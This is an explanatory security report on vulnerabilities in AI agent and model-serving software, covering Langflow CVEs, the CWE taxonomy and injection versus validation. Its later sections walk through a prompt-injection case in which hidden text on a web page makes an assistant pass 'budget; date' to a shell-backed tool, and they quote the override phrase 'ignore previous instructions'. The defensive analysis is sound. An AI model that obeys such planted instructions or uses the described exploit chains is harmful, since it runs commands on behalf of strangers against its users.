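On 20 April 2025, Hou's group counted 320,102 publicly reachable services from 15 frameworks, including 155,423 copies of Ollama. Their one-line descriptions of several frameworks contain the word "local". For example, they found 28,445 public copies of Jan, which they describe as an "interactive local chat UI". The total also includes about 29,000 Jupyter notebooks and FastAPI pages, which are general programming tools and may be unrelated to language models.

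Staying on `localhost` isn't a complete defence either. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three since-patched flaws in Paperclip, a platform for running AI agents. One of them let a malicious web page send commands through a developer's own browser, because local mode treated every request as coming from the administrator.

The real cases below all come from Langflow, an open-source workflow builder for AI agents, which has had flaws of every kind discussed here. IBM handles Langflow's vulnerability reports and publishes many of them, including records for 29 flaws on one day in October 2026, so the range of known flaws doesn't show that Langflow is worse than its competitors.

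### Path traversal

A path is the location of a file, and two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". Suppose a server keeps profile pictures in `/srv/app/pictures/` and finds each one by adding the requested name to the end of that path. A request for `cat.png` returns `/srv/app/pictures/cat.png`, but a request for `../notes.txt` returns `/srv/app/notes.txt`, which nobody meant to publish.

Rejecting names that contain `../` doesn't fully solve the problem. Windows also accepts backslashes, and a web request can contain the dots in an encoded form that the program decodes after the check. Python's standard function for joining paths also discards the folder if the requested name begins with a slash.

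It is safer to work out the final path and then check that it is inside the folder. A check that only compares the opening characters would wrongly accept `/srv/app/pictures-private/`, because it begins with `/srv/app/pictures`. If the server offers only a fixed set of pictures, it can avoid the problem by accepting a picture's number instead of its name.

Langflow had this weakness in its profile-picture download. In versions before 1.7.1, a stranger could use it to read any file that Langflow could open, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). One of those files contained the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens, which show that a user has logged in. Someone with the key can sign a token for any user, so a flaw that only reads files can lead to control of the whole application. Upgrading doesn't help if an attacker already has the key, so operators also had to replace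 it.

The severity score doesn't reflect this second step very well. The US National Vulnerability Database gives the flaw 7.5, the CVSS score for a flaw that lets an attacker read everything but not change anything. Between 19 and 31 August 2026, CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses sending requests that matched the attack. These were attempts, and some may have reached servers that were already up to date.

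### Server-side request forgery

Many applications built on language models fetch web pages, for example to summarise an article. The user supplies an address, and the server downloads the page and passes the text to the model. If the user enters `http://localhost:9000/status`, the server contacts port 9000 on itself, because `localhost` refers to the machine making the request. The user then gets a summary of a status page that they couldn't have opened directly.

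Server-side request forgery (SSRF, or CWE-918) lets an outsider send requests through a server to whatever that server can reach, such as an internal database page or another machine behind the same firewall. Programs inside a private network often accept requests without a password because their developers expected the firewall to keep strangers out. On cloud machines, a particularly valuable target is an internal address that gives programs temporary login credentials. Some cloud providers now require requests to this address to include an extra header, which a simple page fetch doesn't send.

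If the application needs only a few websites, the programmer can list them and refuse everything else. A general page reader needs more steps:

1. Look up the numerical address behind the website's name.
2. Reject it if it belongs to the server itself or to a private network.
3. Connect to the address that passed the check. A second lookup could return a different one.
4. Repeat the check whenever the website redirects the server to another page.

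Blocking all internal addresses would break many normal installations, since a chat front end often has to contact a model server on `localhost`. The programmer can instead allow internal addresses that the administrator put in the settings and reject any that arrive in a user's request.

In August 2026, IBM (2026) disclosed an SSRF flaw in Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.11.1 and scored it at 4.3. The score is low because an attacker needs an account and IBM expected a small loss of confidentiality and no other damage. But the harm depends on what else the server can reach, which IBM can't know. The flaw is more serious for an operator whose internal services trust every request from the Langflow server.

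### Missing authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person may do. Suppose a website for private notes displays note 17 at the address `/notes/17`. If the site doesn't require a login, it lacks authentication, and anyone can read the note. If it requires a login but shows note 17 to every user who logs in, authorization is missing. The second mistake is easier to overlook, because a programmer who tests the site sees a login page and then their own notes, as expected.

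GitLab's *CVE-2026-21445* (2026) describes several important endpoints in Langflow (addresses at which a server accepts requests) that had no login check, so strangers could read users' conversations and transaction histories and delete messages.

The authorization flaw is closely tied to the single-user design. Langflow has an "auto-login" setting that lets people use it without a password. When this setting was off, and the server could therefore have many users, the function that looked up a workflow, or flow, by its identifier didn't check who owned it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34046* (2026), any logged-in user could read, change or delete other people's flows, including passwords for outside services stored in them as plain text. NVD's *CVE-2026-34046 Detail* lists 1.5.1 as the first fixed version.

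An attacker did need the flow's identifier, a long string that is hard to guess. But people share identifiers when they copy links, and programs write them to logs, so developers shouldn't treat an identifier as a password.

Both mistakes become less likely if the safe behaviour is the default. A web framework can require a login at every endpoint unless the programmer marks one as public. To enforce ownership, a database query can select "flow 17 belonging to user 4" instead of fetching flow 17 and relying on a later check. These changes are easy in a new program but tedious in an old one, because somebody has to find every endpoint and every query written for a single user.

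### Resource exhaustion

A server has limited memory, disk space and processor time. Resource exhaustion occurs when one person's requests use so much of these that the server stops working for everyone else. If a website accepts uploads of any size and has 100 gigabytes of free space, a hundred one-gigabyte uploads will fill the disk, even if each one looks ordinary.

In Langflow before version 1.9.1, anyone who could reach the server could upload unlimited data without logging in. The response also revealed where the server had stored the file on disk, which could help with another attack. Kodem's *CVE-2026-55450* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.3 and classifies it as missing authentication. But a login check alone would still let any user with an account fill the disk, so the server also needs limits on the size of each file and on each user's total.

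Model servers are harder to protect because an ordinary request can use a lot of computing time. A short question may keep a graphics processor busy for minutes if it requires a very long answer. Operators can limit answer length and the number of requests each user has running, but a strict limit will also stop some legitimate work.

A regular expression can use up processor time even when the input is tiny. In the pattern `^(a+)+$`, `a+` matches one or more letters "a", and the outer plus sign allows one or more groups of them. The text "aaa" fits the pattern and can be divided into groups in four ways: aaa, aa+a, a+aa and a+a+a.

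If the text is "aaa!", the exclamation mark prevents a match. Many regular-expression engines, including Python's standard one, don't recognise that every grouping will fail for the same reason, so they try each in turn. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide *n* letters into groups:

| Letters before the exclamation mark | Groupings to try |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 512 |
| 20 | 524,288 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 |

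Each extra letter doubles the work, so limiting the input to a few hundred characters would still allow far too many. The programmer can replace the pattern with `^a+$`, which accepts the same texts but has only one way to match each. Another option is to use an engine such as Google's RE2, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Slow patterns seem to be a small part of the problem in language-model software. Wang and colleagues mention them only as an example within a group of five miscellaneous resource flaws, out of 529 overall. Slow patterns may still be easy to miss because a test with normal text finishes instantly.

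### How many public servers have known flaws?

Wang's group also tried to measure how many servers on the public internet were running software with already reported flaws. They selected 233 remotely exploitable flaws in 21 projects, then looked for servers running those projects.

The researchers identified the software by its fingerprint, something distinctive that it sends to every visitor. An Ollama server, for example, returns the words "Ollama is running", and Dify, a workflow builder, has a recognisable icon. They searched for these fingerprints in FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services. They checked whether each match still responded, then looked up its version number, which many of these programs report to any visitor. If the version fell within the range listed in an advisory, they counted the server as vulnerable. A Langflow server reporting version 1.6.0,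 for instance, would match an advisory for all versions before 1.7.1.

FOFA listed 353,211 matching services, but only 63,243 (17.9%) responded. Of those, 28,870 (45.6%) were running a version with at least one of the flaws. The table shows some of the larger projects. Open WebUI is a chat front end, Gradio is a toolkit for building web demonstrations, and RAGFlow answers questions from a collection of documents.

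| Project | Listed in FOFA | Responded | With a known flaw | Share of those that responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 100,706 | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Open WebUI | 67,490 | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Dify | 41,438 | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Gradio | 26,610 | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
| RAGFlow | 4,791 | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| All 21 projects | 353,211 | 63,243 | 28,870 | 46% |

Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify account for 91.6% of the vulnerable services. Among the other 18 projects, only about 10% of the responding services had a known flaw. The overall rate of 45.6% therefore mostly reflects how slowly people update three popular programs, and it would be a poor estimate for a project chosen at random.

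Over 70% of the paper's results were of high or critical severity, but each result is a pairing of one service with one flaw. There were 133,411 pairs, almost five for each vulnerable service, so a server that nobody had updated for a year could account for many of them. The paper doesn't report what share of servers had at least one severe flaw. It also states that 35.5% of the pairs put model files at risk, but its own counts (28,862 out of 133,411) give 21.6%. The 35.5% is a share of the 81,294 pairs that the researchers linked to important parts of a language-model system.

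Matching version numbers can overcount vulnerable servers for several reasons:

- **The fix may not change the version number.** A company can add a repair to an old release and keep its number.
- **The advisory may list too many versions.** For a Langflow flaw disclosed in October 2026, IBM lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, while the author of a public testing tool lists only 1.5.0 to 1.11.4.
- **The flaw may depend on a setting.** A server can have the faulty code with the affected feature turned off.
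- **The attacker may need an account.** "Remotely exploitable" means that an attack can come over the network, which isn't the same as saying that a stranger can carry it out.
- **The server may not be what it seems.** Security companies run decoy servers that imitate vulnerable software to attract attackers.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their matching could produce both false positives and false negatives. Testing each flaw directly would be more accurate, but for many flaws that would mean attacking someone else's computer.

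The number of exposed Ollama servers is uncertain. Wang's group found 100,706 Ollama services in FOFA but got a response from only 8,103. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, from a separate project with Censys, reports 175,108 unique Ollama hosts over 293 days. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* adds that about 23,000 of those hosts accounted for most of the activity. Many home internet connections change address, so a long scan may count one computer repeatedly. The studies also took place at different times, but the twentyfold difference between 8,103 and 175,108 is more likely to come from what they counted than from a sudden change in how people use Ollama.

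Version matching can also undercount, because it only includes flaws that people have already found. In Wang's scan, at most 40 of the 987 responding Langflow services had a known flaw. IBM later disclosed flaws that it said had been in every release since 1.0.0, so most of the 987 were probably vulnerable when they were scanned.

### The Langflow flaws of October 2026

Langflow users build flows by connecting components, which can contain Python code. Running users' code on the server is therefore a normal feature, and the server's main protection is authentication. With auto-login turned on, Langflow skips authentication and treats every visitor as a superuser with full control. This is convenient on a laptop, but on a public server it lets anyone run code.

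IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (July 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit an earlier flaw in Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 in their default configuration. The auto-login endpoint issued a token with superuser rights to anyone on the network who requested one. With that token, the attacker could submit code to an endpoint meant to validate component code.

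The checking endpoint executed the function definitions it received. This sounds harmless, because defining a function doesn't run the instructions inside it, but Python does run some parts of a definition immediately. In the example below, it prints "hello" while working out the default value for `name`, even if nobody ever calls `greet`:

```
def greet(name=print("hello")):
    return name
```

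An attacker could put a harmful instruction in the same place. A program can check the grammar of Python code without executing it, and doing so would have avoided this weakness.

IBM fixed the July flaw in version 1.10.1, but the default remained. On 28 October it disclosed four more flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). IBM scored two of them at 9.8 and said an attacker needed no account for either. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) classifies one, CVE-2026-93680, as improper authentication (CWE-287) and the other, CVE-2026-110186, as code injection (CWE-94).

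Trent explains how an attacker could combine them:

1. The attacker sends a request to the auto-login endpoint and receives a superuser session. Earlier repairs had made the tokens expire sooner but hadn't stopped Langflow from giving them to strangers.
2. With this session, the attacker connects to Langflow's MCP server and lists the tools it offers, including tools for creating and running flows.
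3. The attacker creates a flow with a component that contains their own Python code.
4. Langflow runs the flow, and the code can do anything on the server that Langflow itself can do.

This sequence is plausible, but it is more detailed than anything IBM has published. In its bulletin, IBM attributes one flaw to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" and says attackers could exploit another through the listing of MCP tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, also notes how briefly the bulletin describes these flaws. Since IBM scored the code-injection flaw as needing no account, an attacker may not need to exploit the authentication flaw first.

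The early steps have some independent support. A module in Metasploit, a public collection of security-testing tools, connects to Langflow's MCP server without a password and lists its tools, but doesn't run any code on the server. Its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with auto-login on. IBM hasn't said whether turning auto-login off protects a server, which matters to operators who can't upgrade immediately because IBM offers no other workaround.

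The other two flaws require an account. One lets a user make Langflow's built-in AI assistant produce or submit code that runs commands on the server, and the other exposes stored credentials.

Version 1.13.0 fixes all four flaws and turns auto-login off by default. Langflow's developers released it on 22 October, the same day as version 1.12.8, which still has the flaws, so someone who installed a release from that day could still have them. Anyone who relied on auto-login also has to set up a password before upgrading or risk losing access, which gives people a reason to delay upgrading.

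The auto-login default has also made other flaws worse. Langflow's Python Interpreter component was supposed to limit which functions a user's code could call, but it left Python's built-in functions available. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection*, auto-login let people without an account exploit this. If the default had been changed earlier, attackers would have had to log in before exploiting several flaws, including ones that nobody had found yet.

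IBM filed the July attack under code injection, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) lists the auto-login endpoint separately as missing authentication (CWE-306). The October flaw in the same feature was given a third label, improper authentication. As with SGLang's pickle flaws, a count of these records would not show their common cause.

Attackers were already targeting Langflow. By the end of October, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws included six in Langflow, but not the four October flaws. By then, Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, had also reported attacks on another flaw that let strangers run Python code.

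Turning off auto-login protects a server from strangers but not from its own users. On 3 December 2026, IBM disclosed an authorization flaw in Langflow 1.13.0, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) lists with a score of 8.8. Langflow didn't properly separate user storage from flow storage, so someone with an ordinary account could read or alter data they weren't authorized to access. Operators who had upgraded in October to keep strangers out needed to upgrade again, to version 1.13.1, to separate their users' data.

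## How does improper input validation relate to injection?

Improper input validation and injection are different mistakes, although the first often leads to the second. Validation checks whether input is acceptable, while neutralization keeps it from acting as instructions when the program passes it to a database, a command line or another interpreter. Many programs need both, and doing one well doesn't accomplish the other.

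### Acceptable input can still break a query

Suppose a staff directory finds phone numbers by surname, and the program builds its database query by pasting the name between two apostrophes:

```
query = "SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

This works for Silva, but for O'Brien the query ends with `surname = 'O'Brien'`. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, an apostrophe ends a piece of text, so the database treats `O` as the whole value and tries to read `Brien'` as part of the query. O'Brien's name only causes an error, but someone could use SQL injection (CWE-89) to get the whole directory by entering text after the apostrophe that adds a condition true for every row.

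MITRE's *CWE-20* gives the example of the surname O'Reilly, which validation should accept because it is a valid name. It adds that deleting the apostrophe might reduce the risk of injection but would record the wrong name.

The programmer has to neutralize the apostrophe instead. One way is escaping, which means rewriting special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary ones. In SQL, that means doubling the apostrophe: `'O''Brien'`. It is usually safer to use a parameterised query, which keeps the value out of the query text altogether:

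```
db.execute("SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?", [surname])
```

The question mark is a placeholder, and the database treats whatever the program supplies for it only as a value. A placeholder can't stand for the name of a table or column, though. If users can choose which column to sort by, the programmer should validate their choice by comparing it with a short list of permitted columns.

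By contrast, the tensor with 65,536 rows and 65,537 columns, whose size overflowed a 32-bit integer, exposed a failure of input validation but not an injection flaw. The program should have rejected the tensor, but escaping would not have helped because nothing in its shape acts as an instruction.

| Input | Should the program accept it? | Can it act as instructions? | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
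| `O'Brien` as a surname | Yes | Yes, if pasted into SQL | Neutralization |
| 65,536 × 65,537 as a tensor shape | No | No | Validation |
| `17 OR 1=1` as a customer number | No | Yes, if pasted into SQL | Either |

The last row shows why people confuse the two. If a customer number may contain only digits, checking for digits also prevents SQL injection. But the check has to be strict. MITRE's example is a birthday field that accepts only digits and dashes. The text `2009-01-09--` passes, but two dashes begin a comment in SQL, so the database would ignore the rest of the query. A check for a real date would have rejected it.

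MITRE's *CWE-74*, the general entry for injection, attributes the confusion to people who don't distinguish an attack from one of the defences against it.

### A tool that searches notes

The same mistake is easy to make in an agent tool. The simplified Python function below lets a model search a folder of notes with `grep`, a standard program that prints the lines matching a pattern. The `-r` option makes `grep` search every file in the folder.

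```
def search_notes(term):
    return subprocess.run("grep -r " + term, shell=True, cwd="notes")
```

The setting `shell=True` passes the text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell treats spaces, apostrophes and semicolons as part of its syntax.

| Search term | What happens |
|---|---|
| `budget` | `grep` finds the lines that contain "budget" |
| `budget 2026` | `grep` looks for "budget" in a file named "2026" |
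| `O'Brien` | The shell finds no closing apostrophe and reports an error |
| `budget; date` | The shell runs `grep`, then runs `date`, which prints the time |

Printing the time is harmless, but a caller could put any other command after the semicolon, and it would run with all the tool's permissions. This is operating-system command injection (CWE-78). The second and third searches are ordinary, so a programmer might learn of the flaw from a user's complaint before an attacker finds it.

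### Why a list of forbidden characters is fragile

Rejecting search terms that contain a semicolon doesn't prevent injection, because `&` and `|` can also join commands. Even if the programmer blocks those too, the shell still runs whatever is inside `$( )` or between backticks, and `>` makes it write the output to a file. Blocking `&` also prevents people from searching for "R&D".

Newlines are easy to forget when validating input, because nobody can type one into an ordinary search box. The shell treats a newline as the end of a command, much like a semicolon. A model can easily include one in a tool's arguments, because the arguments are sent as JSON, which can encode newlines.

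Improper input validation allowed command injection in ag2, an open-source framework for building agents. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), published on 5 November, the filter in ag2's `ShellAdapter` didn't block newlines or carriage returns, so an attacker could add further shell commands. The flaw affects versions from 0.13.2 up to but not including 1.1.1, and has a severity score of 8.8. An attacker needs some access to the system first, and OffSeq had no evidence of exploitation when it published.

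The record lists CWE-78 for the command injection and CWE-184, which MITRE names "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", for the faulty defence. A reader can see from the two together that the developers knew about the danger and chose a weak way to prevent it. Adding two characters to the list would stop this attack but leave the design unchanged.

MS-Agent had a similar problem. Its shell tool used regular expressions to block unsafe commands, but CERT/CC found that crafted input could bypass them (CVE-2026-2256).

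A list of permitted commands can also fail if the program compares it with the wrong thing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54051* describes a flaw in Network-AI, which coordinates agents. An administrator could permit `git *`, meaning the version-control program Git with any arguments. Network-AI compared this pattern with the whole command text and then passed the text to a shell. A command that began with `git status;` matched, and the shell treated whatever came after the semicolon as a second command.

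MITRE recommends listing acceptable inputs instead of relying on a list of bad ones, which will probably miss something, though it considers such lists useful for detecting attacks. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-461* (2026), an advisory for the agent framework PraisonAI, recommends both rejecting dangerous characters and passing commands as argument lists. Rejecting characters may be a reasonable stopgap, but using argument lists removes most of the need for it.

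### Removing the shell

Python can start `grep` directly if the programmer supplies the program's name and its arguments as a list:

```
subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", term], cwd="notes")
```

The operating system now passes the whole term to `grep` as one argument, without going through a shell, so `budget; date` is only a search for those characters. Searches for `O'Brien` and `budget 2026` also work. Network-AI's developers made the same change in version 5.9.1 and also began rejecting shell characters outside quotation marks.

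But `grep` treats an argument that begins with a dash as an option. If the term is `--help`, `grep` prints its instructions instead of searching. The `--file` option is more worrying because it makes `grep` read its search patterns from a file. A caller could name a file outside the notes folder and learn from the results whether any of its lines also appear in the notes.

This is argument injection (CWE-88), and with some programs it is much more serious. MITRE's *CWE-77* gives the example of a Python tool that avoided command injection when it called Git but accepted input beginning with a dash, which could lead to code execution. University of Bamberg's *CWE-88*, a copy of the catalogue's entry, warns that programmers who have dealt with the shell's special characters may feel especially safe about options.

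MITRE also describes a program that lists files and accepts only letters, digits, underscores and dashes in a file name. The check blocks semicolons and slashes, but it accepts `-aR`, which makes the program list every subfolder as well. One fix is to require a letter or digit at the start, but that would be a poor rule for searching notes, since someone might want to find "-5 degrees". The other is to put `--` before the search term, which marks the end of `grep`'s options.

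Even then, `grep` treats the term as a regular expression, in which a dot matches any character, so a search for "3.5" also finds "345". The `-F` option turns this off:

```
subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", "-F", "--", term], cwd="notes")
```

The original function exposed the term to three interpreters, each needing its own fix: the shell, the option parser and the pattern matcher. The programmer could avoid all three by reading the files in Python and checking whether each line contains the term. MITRE generally recommends using library functions instead of outside programs where possible.

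The tool still needs to validate its input. An empty search term contains no instructions, but it matches every line and returns the whole collection. The programmer should probably reject empty terms, and should also limit the length of the term and the number of results.

### When the input is supposed to be code

Code injection (CWE-94) occurs when untrusted text becomes part of a program that an interpreter runs. A calculator tool that uses Python's `eval` to work out `2 + 3` will also run any other Python expression it receives. The programmer can avoid this by writing a small parser that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs.

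That repair isn't available if the tool's purpose is to run code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-37003* (2026) describes a flaw in the agent framework Agno, up to version 2.5.8. Its `PythonTools` and `ShellTools` components passed arguments written by the model directly to functions that run Python code and system commands. An attacker could exploit this by putting instructions in a web page or document that the agent processed.

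Escaping the arguments to a tool that runs code would defeat the tool's purpose, because the text has to act as instructions. Validation is also difficult, since harmful and useful programs often use the same operations. The remaining options are to limit who can supply the code and what the code can access. A tool with one fixed operation, such as searching notes, is much easier to secure than a general-purpose shell, even if the model can use either to find the same line.

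### Where the weaknesses sit in the catalogue

The CWE catalogue arranges the same entries in several ways, called views. The table uses the main view, where every entry descends from a pillar.

| Weakness | Level | Parent | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20, improper input validation | Class | CWE-707 | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization |
| CWE-74, injection | Class | CWE-707 | CWE-707 |
| CWE-77, command injection | Class | CWE-74 | CWE-707 |
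| CWE-78, operating-system command injection | Base | CWE-77 | CWE-707 |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | Base | CWE-943, faulty data queries, which is under CWE-74 | CWE-707 |
| CWE-94, code injection | Base | CWE-74, among others | CWE-707 |
| CWE-22, path traversal | Base | CWE-706, names that lead to the wrong resource, among others | CWE-664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime |
| CWE-119, access outside a memory buffer | Class | CWE-118 | CWE-664 |
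| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | Base | CWE-913, poor control of code resources | CWE-664 |

This report uses the parents of CWE-20, CWE-89 and CWE-502 from the 4.x versions of the catalogue. Version 5.0 changed some relationships of all three, according to MITRE's list of changes, which could mean a new parent or only a new cross-reference.

Improper input validation (CWE-20) and injection (CWE-74) are siblings in this arrangement, so injection is not a type of improper input validation. The catalogue connects them with a "can precede" relationship instead. A missing check can come before injection, path traversal or a memory error, but each of these can also happen for other reasons. In an older view, Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, memory buffer errors (CWE-119) are a child of CWE-20, so someone who learned that scheme could reasonably call every buffer overflow a validation flaw.

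MITRE carefully separates validation from neutralization, yet oddly places validation under a pillar called "Improper Neutralization". Because of this placement, the neutralization group in the study by Lai and colleagues consisted mostly of missing checks. MITRE has warned that the placement may change. Version 5.0 at least labels the difference, in new fields that describe what kind of behaviour went wrong. GCVE's *CWE-20* lists the behaviour as "Validation", and its *CWE-74* lists it as "Neutralization".

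Unsafe deserialization is classified separately from injection, even though a pickle file is data that acts as instructions. In an injection flaw, the program writes a command and the attacker's text changes its meaning. When a program loads an attacker's pickle file, it writes no command for the attacker to change, because the whole file comes from the attacker.

### Why CWE-20 is a poor label

MITRE discourages using CWE-20 as a label because people often choose it when a report contains little information or when a narrower entry would fit. They also use it when the program should have transformed the input safely instead of rejecting it. The confusion comes partly from the term "input validation", which many programmers use for any treatment of input, including escaping and removing dangerous characters.

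MITRE advises finding the root cause first. If the program failed to escape something, CWE-116 may fit, and if a filter failed to remove something, CWE-790 may fit. If the program really did fail to check its input, one of the narrower validation entries usually says more:

| What the program failed to check | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity | CWE-1284 | A tensor shape with too many elements |
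| A position | CWE-1285 | A sparse tensor with a value outside its own dimensions |
| Correct syntax | CWE-1286 | A configuration file with a missing bracket |
| A type | CWE-1287 | Text where an operation needs a number |
| Consistency | CWE-1288 | A list of values and a list of positions with different lengths |

To distinguish injection from improper input validation (CWE-20), it helps to ask whether legitimate input could trigger the flaw. The name O'Brien is legitimate, yet it breaks both the staff directory and the first version of `search_notes`, so a stricter check would be the wrong fix and CWE-20 the wrong label. A tensor with an impossible shape is never legitimate, so the mistake in that case is the missing check.

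Some flaws need two labels because one mistake leads to another. MITRE's example from language-model software is "Probllama", a flaw in Ollama. The program didn't check the format of a digest it received from a model registry, which should have been a string of characters identifying a file's contents. An attacker who controlled the registry could send a path instead and reach files outside the intended folder. The missing check is CWE-1287, and the result is a form of path traversal.

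MITRE marks CWE-20 (improper input validation) as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products. This is plausible for numerical libraries, because many of their flaws are missing tensor checks. But MITRE also says in the same entry that the label is not useful for analysing trends, so a large number of CWE-20 records is weak evidence on its own. Some of those records will be injection flaws that somebody described only briefly.

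### Is prompt injection an injection flaw?

Both its name and MITRE's catalogue suggest that prompt injection is a kind of injection. MITRE lists it as CWE-1427, a child of command injection, because it considers a prompt to act as a command to the model. In MITRE's example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers that the user supplies. An attacker adds to the second number a request to ignore the earlier instructions and write a poem about parrots. The program pastes this into its prompt, just as the staff directory pasted a surname into its query.

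The fix in that example, accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, works because the field is so narrow. A program that summarizes articles can't use such a rule, since an article may contain any text, including a discussion of prompt injection that quotes "ignore previous instructions". That article is legitimate input, just as the surname O'Brien is in a SQL query. SQL has a reliable way to neutralize the apostrophe, but a prompt has no equivalent for a sentence.

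The case against this classification comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. It argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous, although the NCSC had earlier suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future" (Malwarebytes, *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC*, 2025). A database engine processes queries and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, train the model to prioritise instructions, or try to detect attacks, but David C describes these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks.

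David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy, listed in the catalogue as CWE-441, is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that the risk will remain with a language model. David C therefore recommends that developers limit the damage it can do and avoid using a model where they can't tolerate the risk.

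One objection is that the comparison makes SQL injection look more solved than it is. David C writes that websites now rarely have it, but it ranked second in MITRE's 2025 list, up one place from the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Parameterised queries have been a complete fix for years, but programmers don't always use them. This weakens the historical comparison but doesn't answer the technical argument, because careful prompts don't make a programmer safe from prompt injection the way parameterised queries do from SQL injection.

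MITRE's entry is more optimistic about the defences. It rates sanitizing user input as highly effective and suggests that telling a model to refuse requests for a secret significantly reduces the risk. David C's caution seems more justified for free text, because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. MITRE partly concedes this by also recommending that developers keep secrets out of the prompt.

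The two positions are closer than they look. In its notes on using CWE-1427, MITRE says another weakness may be the root cause if the prompt includes text from an outside source that the program shouldn't have trusted. That covers many indirect attacks, where the instructions arrive in a document or web page, which are the attacks that most concern the NCSC. However, MITRE still kept CWE-1427 under command injection in version 5.0, ten months after the NCSC's article.

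Prompt injection, like other injection flaws, occurs when data ends up acting as instructions, but unlike them it has no complete fix. The shared cause is a fair reason to group them when counting flaws, but the grouping could mislead someone trying to fix them if it suggests that the right escaping function would solve prompt injection.

A single vulnerability record can involve both command injection and prompt injection. In November 2026, Amazon's cloud division disclosed a flaw in Kiro Web, which gives subscribers a hosted development environment with a coding agent. According to CIRCL, crafted content that the agent repeated back to the user could run commands in that environment. The record lists both CWE-78 (OS command injection) and CWE-1427 (improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting). The flaw affected agents running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5,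 whereas an apostrophe can break a badly built SQL query regardless of who sends it.

The ordinary weakness in such a combination can still be fixed. The final version of `search_notes` is not vulnerable to command injection even if the model calling it follows a stranger's instructions, although the stranger can still choose what the tool searches for.

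## How does a model's output reach a flaw in a tool?

To exploit a flaw in an agent's tool, an attacker must get text to it. That text usually arrives through the model, which writes the tool's arguments after reading material that strangers may have written. Security researchers call the point where untrusted data enters a program the source, and the point where it reaches a dangerous operation the sink. A programmer can trace every step between the two in ordinary code, but this is harder with a model in between, because nobody can list which inputs will lead it to write which arguments.

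### From a web page to a shell

The first version of `search_notes` pasted its search term into a `grep` command and passed that command to a shell. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read an article about household budgets and compare it with their notes. The article's author has added a sentence, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to search the notes for `budget; date`, the search term that also made the shell print the time.

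The assistant first downloads the page. The user trusts the article enough to want a summary, but hasn't agreed to follow its author's instructions. The download tool doesn't check the page for hostile instructions, which is reasonable because its job is to fetch whatever page the user wants.

The application then adds the article to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input, including the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model may follow the hidden sentence as an instruction, even if the application marks the article as outside material. It may also ignore the sentence or warn the user. An attacker who puts the sentence on many pages needs it to work only occasionally.

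If it does work, the model writes a tool call, and the application sends it to the MCP server:

```
{"name": "search_notes", "arguments": {"term": "budget; date"}}
```

The application accepts the call because the user has allowed the assistant to search the notes. Some applications ask the user to approve each call, which helps only if the user notices the semicolon and knows what it does.

The server checks the call against the tool's schema, which describes the arguments the tool accepts. The schema requires `term` to be text, and `budget; date` is text. The developer who wrote the schema was probably thinking of the user's own searches, and nothing in the message shows that this term came from a web page.

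Finally, the function builds its command, and the shell runs `grep` and then `date`. The operating system allows both because the server runs under the user's account.

Fixing the function is the most reliable way to block this path. The repaired `search_notes` passes the same term to `grep` as plain text, regardless of what the model or the user missed earlier.

The security company Snyk illustrates the later steps with a tool that looks up JavaScript packages. A user asks about a package but adds a semicolon and a harmless command to its name, and the tool pastes the whole name into a shell command. In Snyk's demonstration, the request went through Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. This is evidence that a model can copy shell characters into an argument, but because the user typed those characters, it doesn't show how often a web page could cause a model to do the same.

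### Whose authority does the tool use?

A developer might have used `search_notes` in a private script for years before making it available to a model. During that time, anyone who could put a semicolon in the search term was already typing on that computer and could have run `date` directly, so the function had a weakness but not a vulnerability. Turning it into a tool takes a few extra lines and leaves the function unchanged, so a developer could easily do this without reviewing the old code.

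The seriousness of the flaw depends on the difference between what the attacker could already do and what the tool can do:

| Who controls the search term | What they can already do | What the flaw adds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, on their own computer | Run any command | Nothing |
| A customer of a company's chatbot | Send messages | Commands on the company's server |
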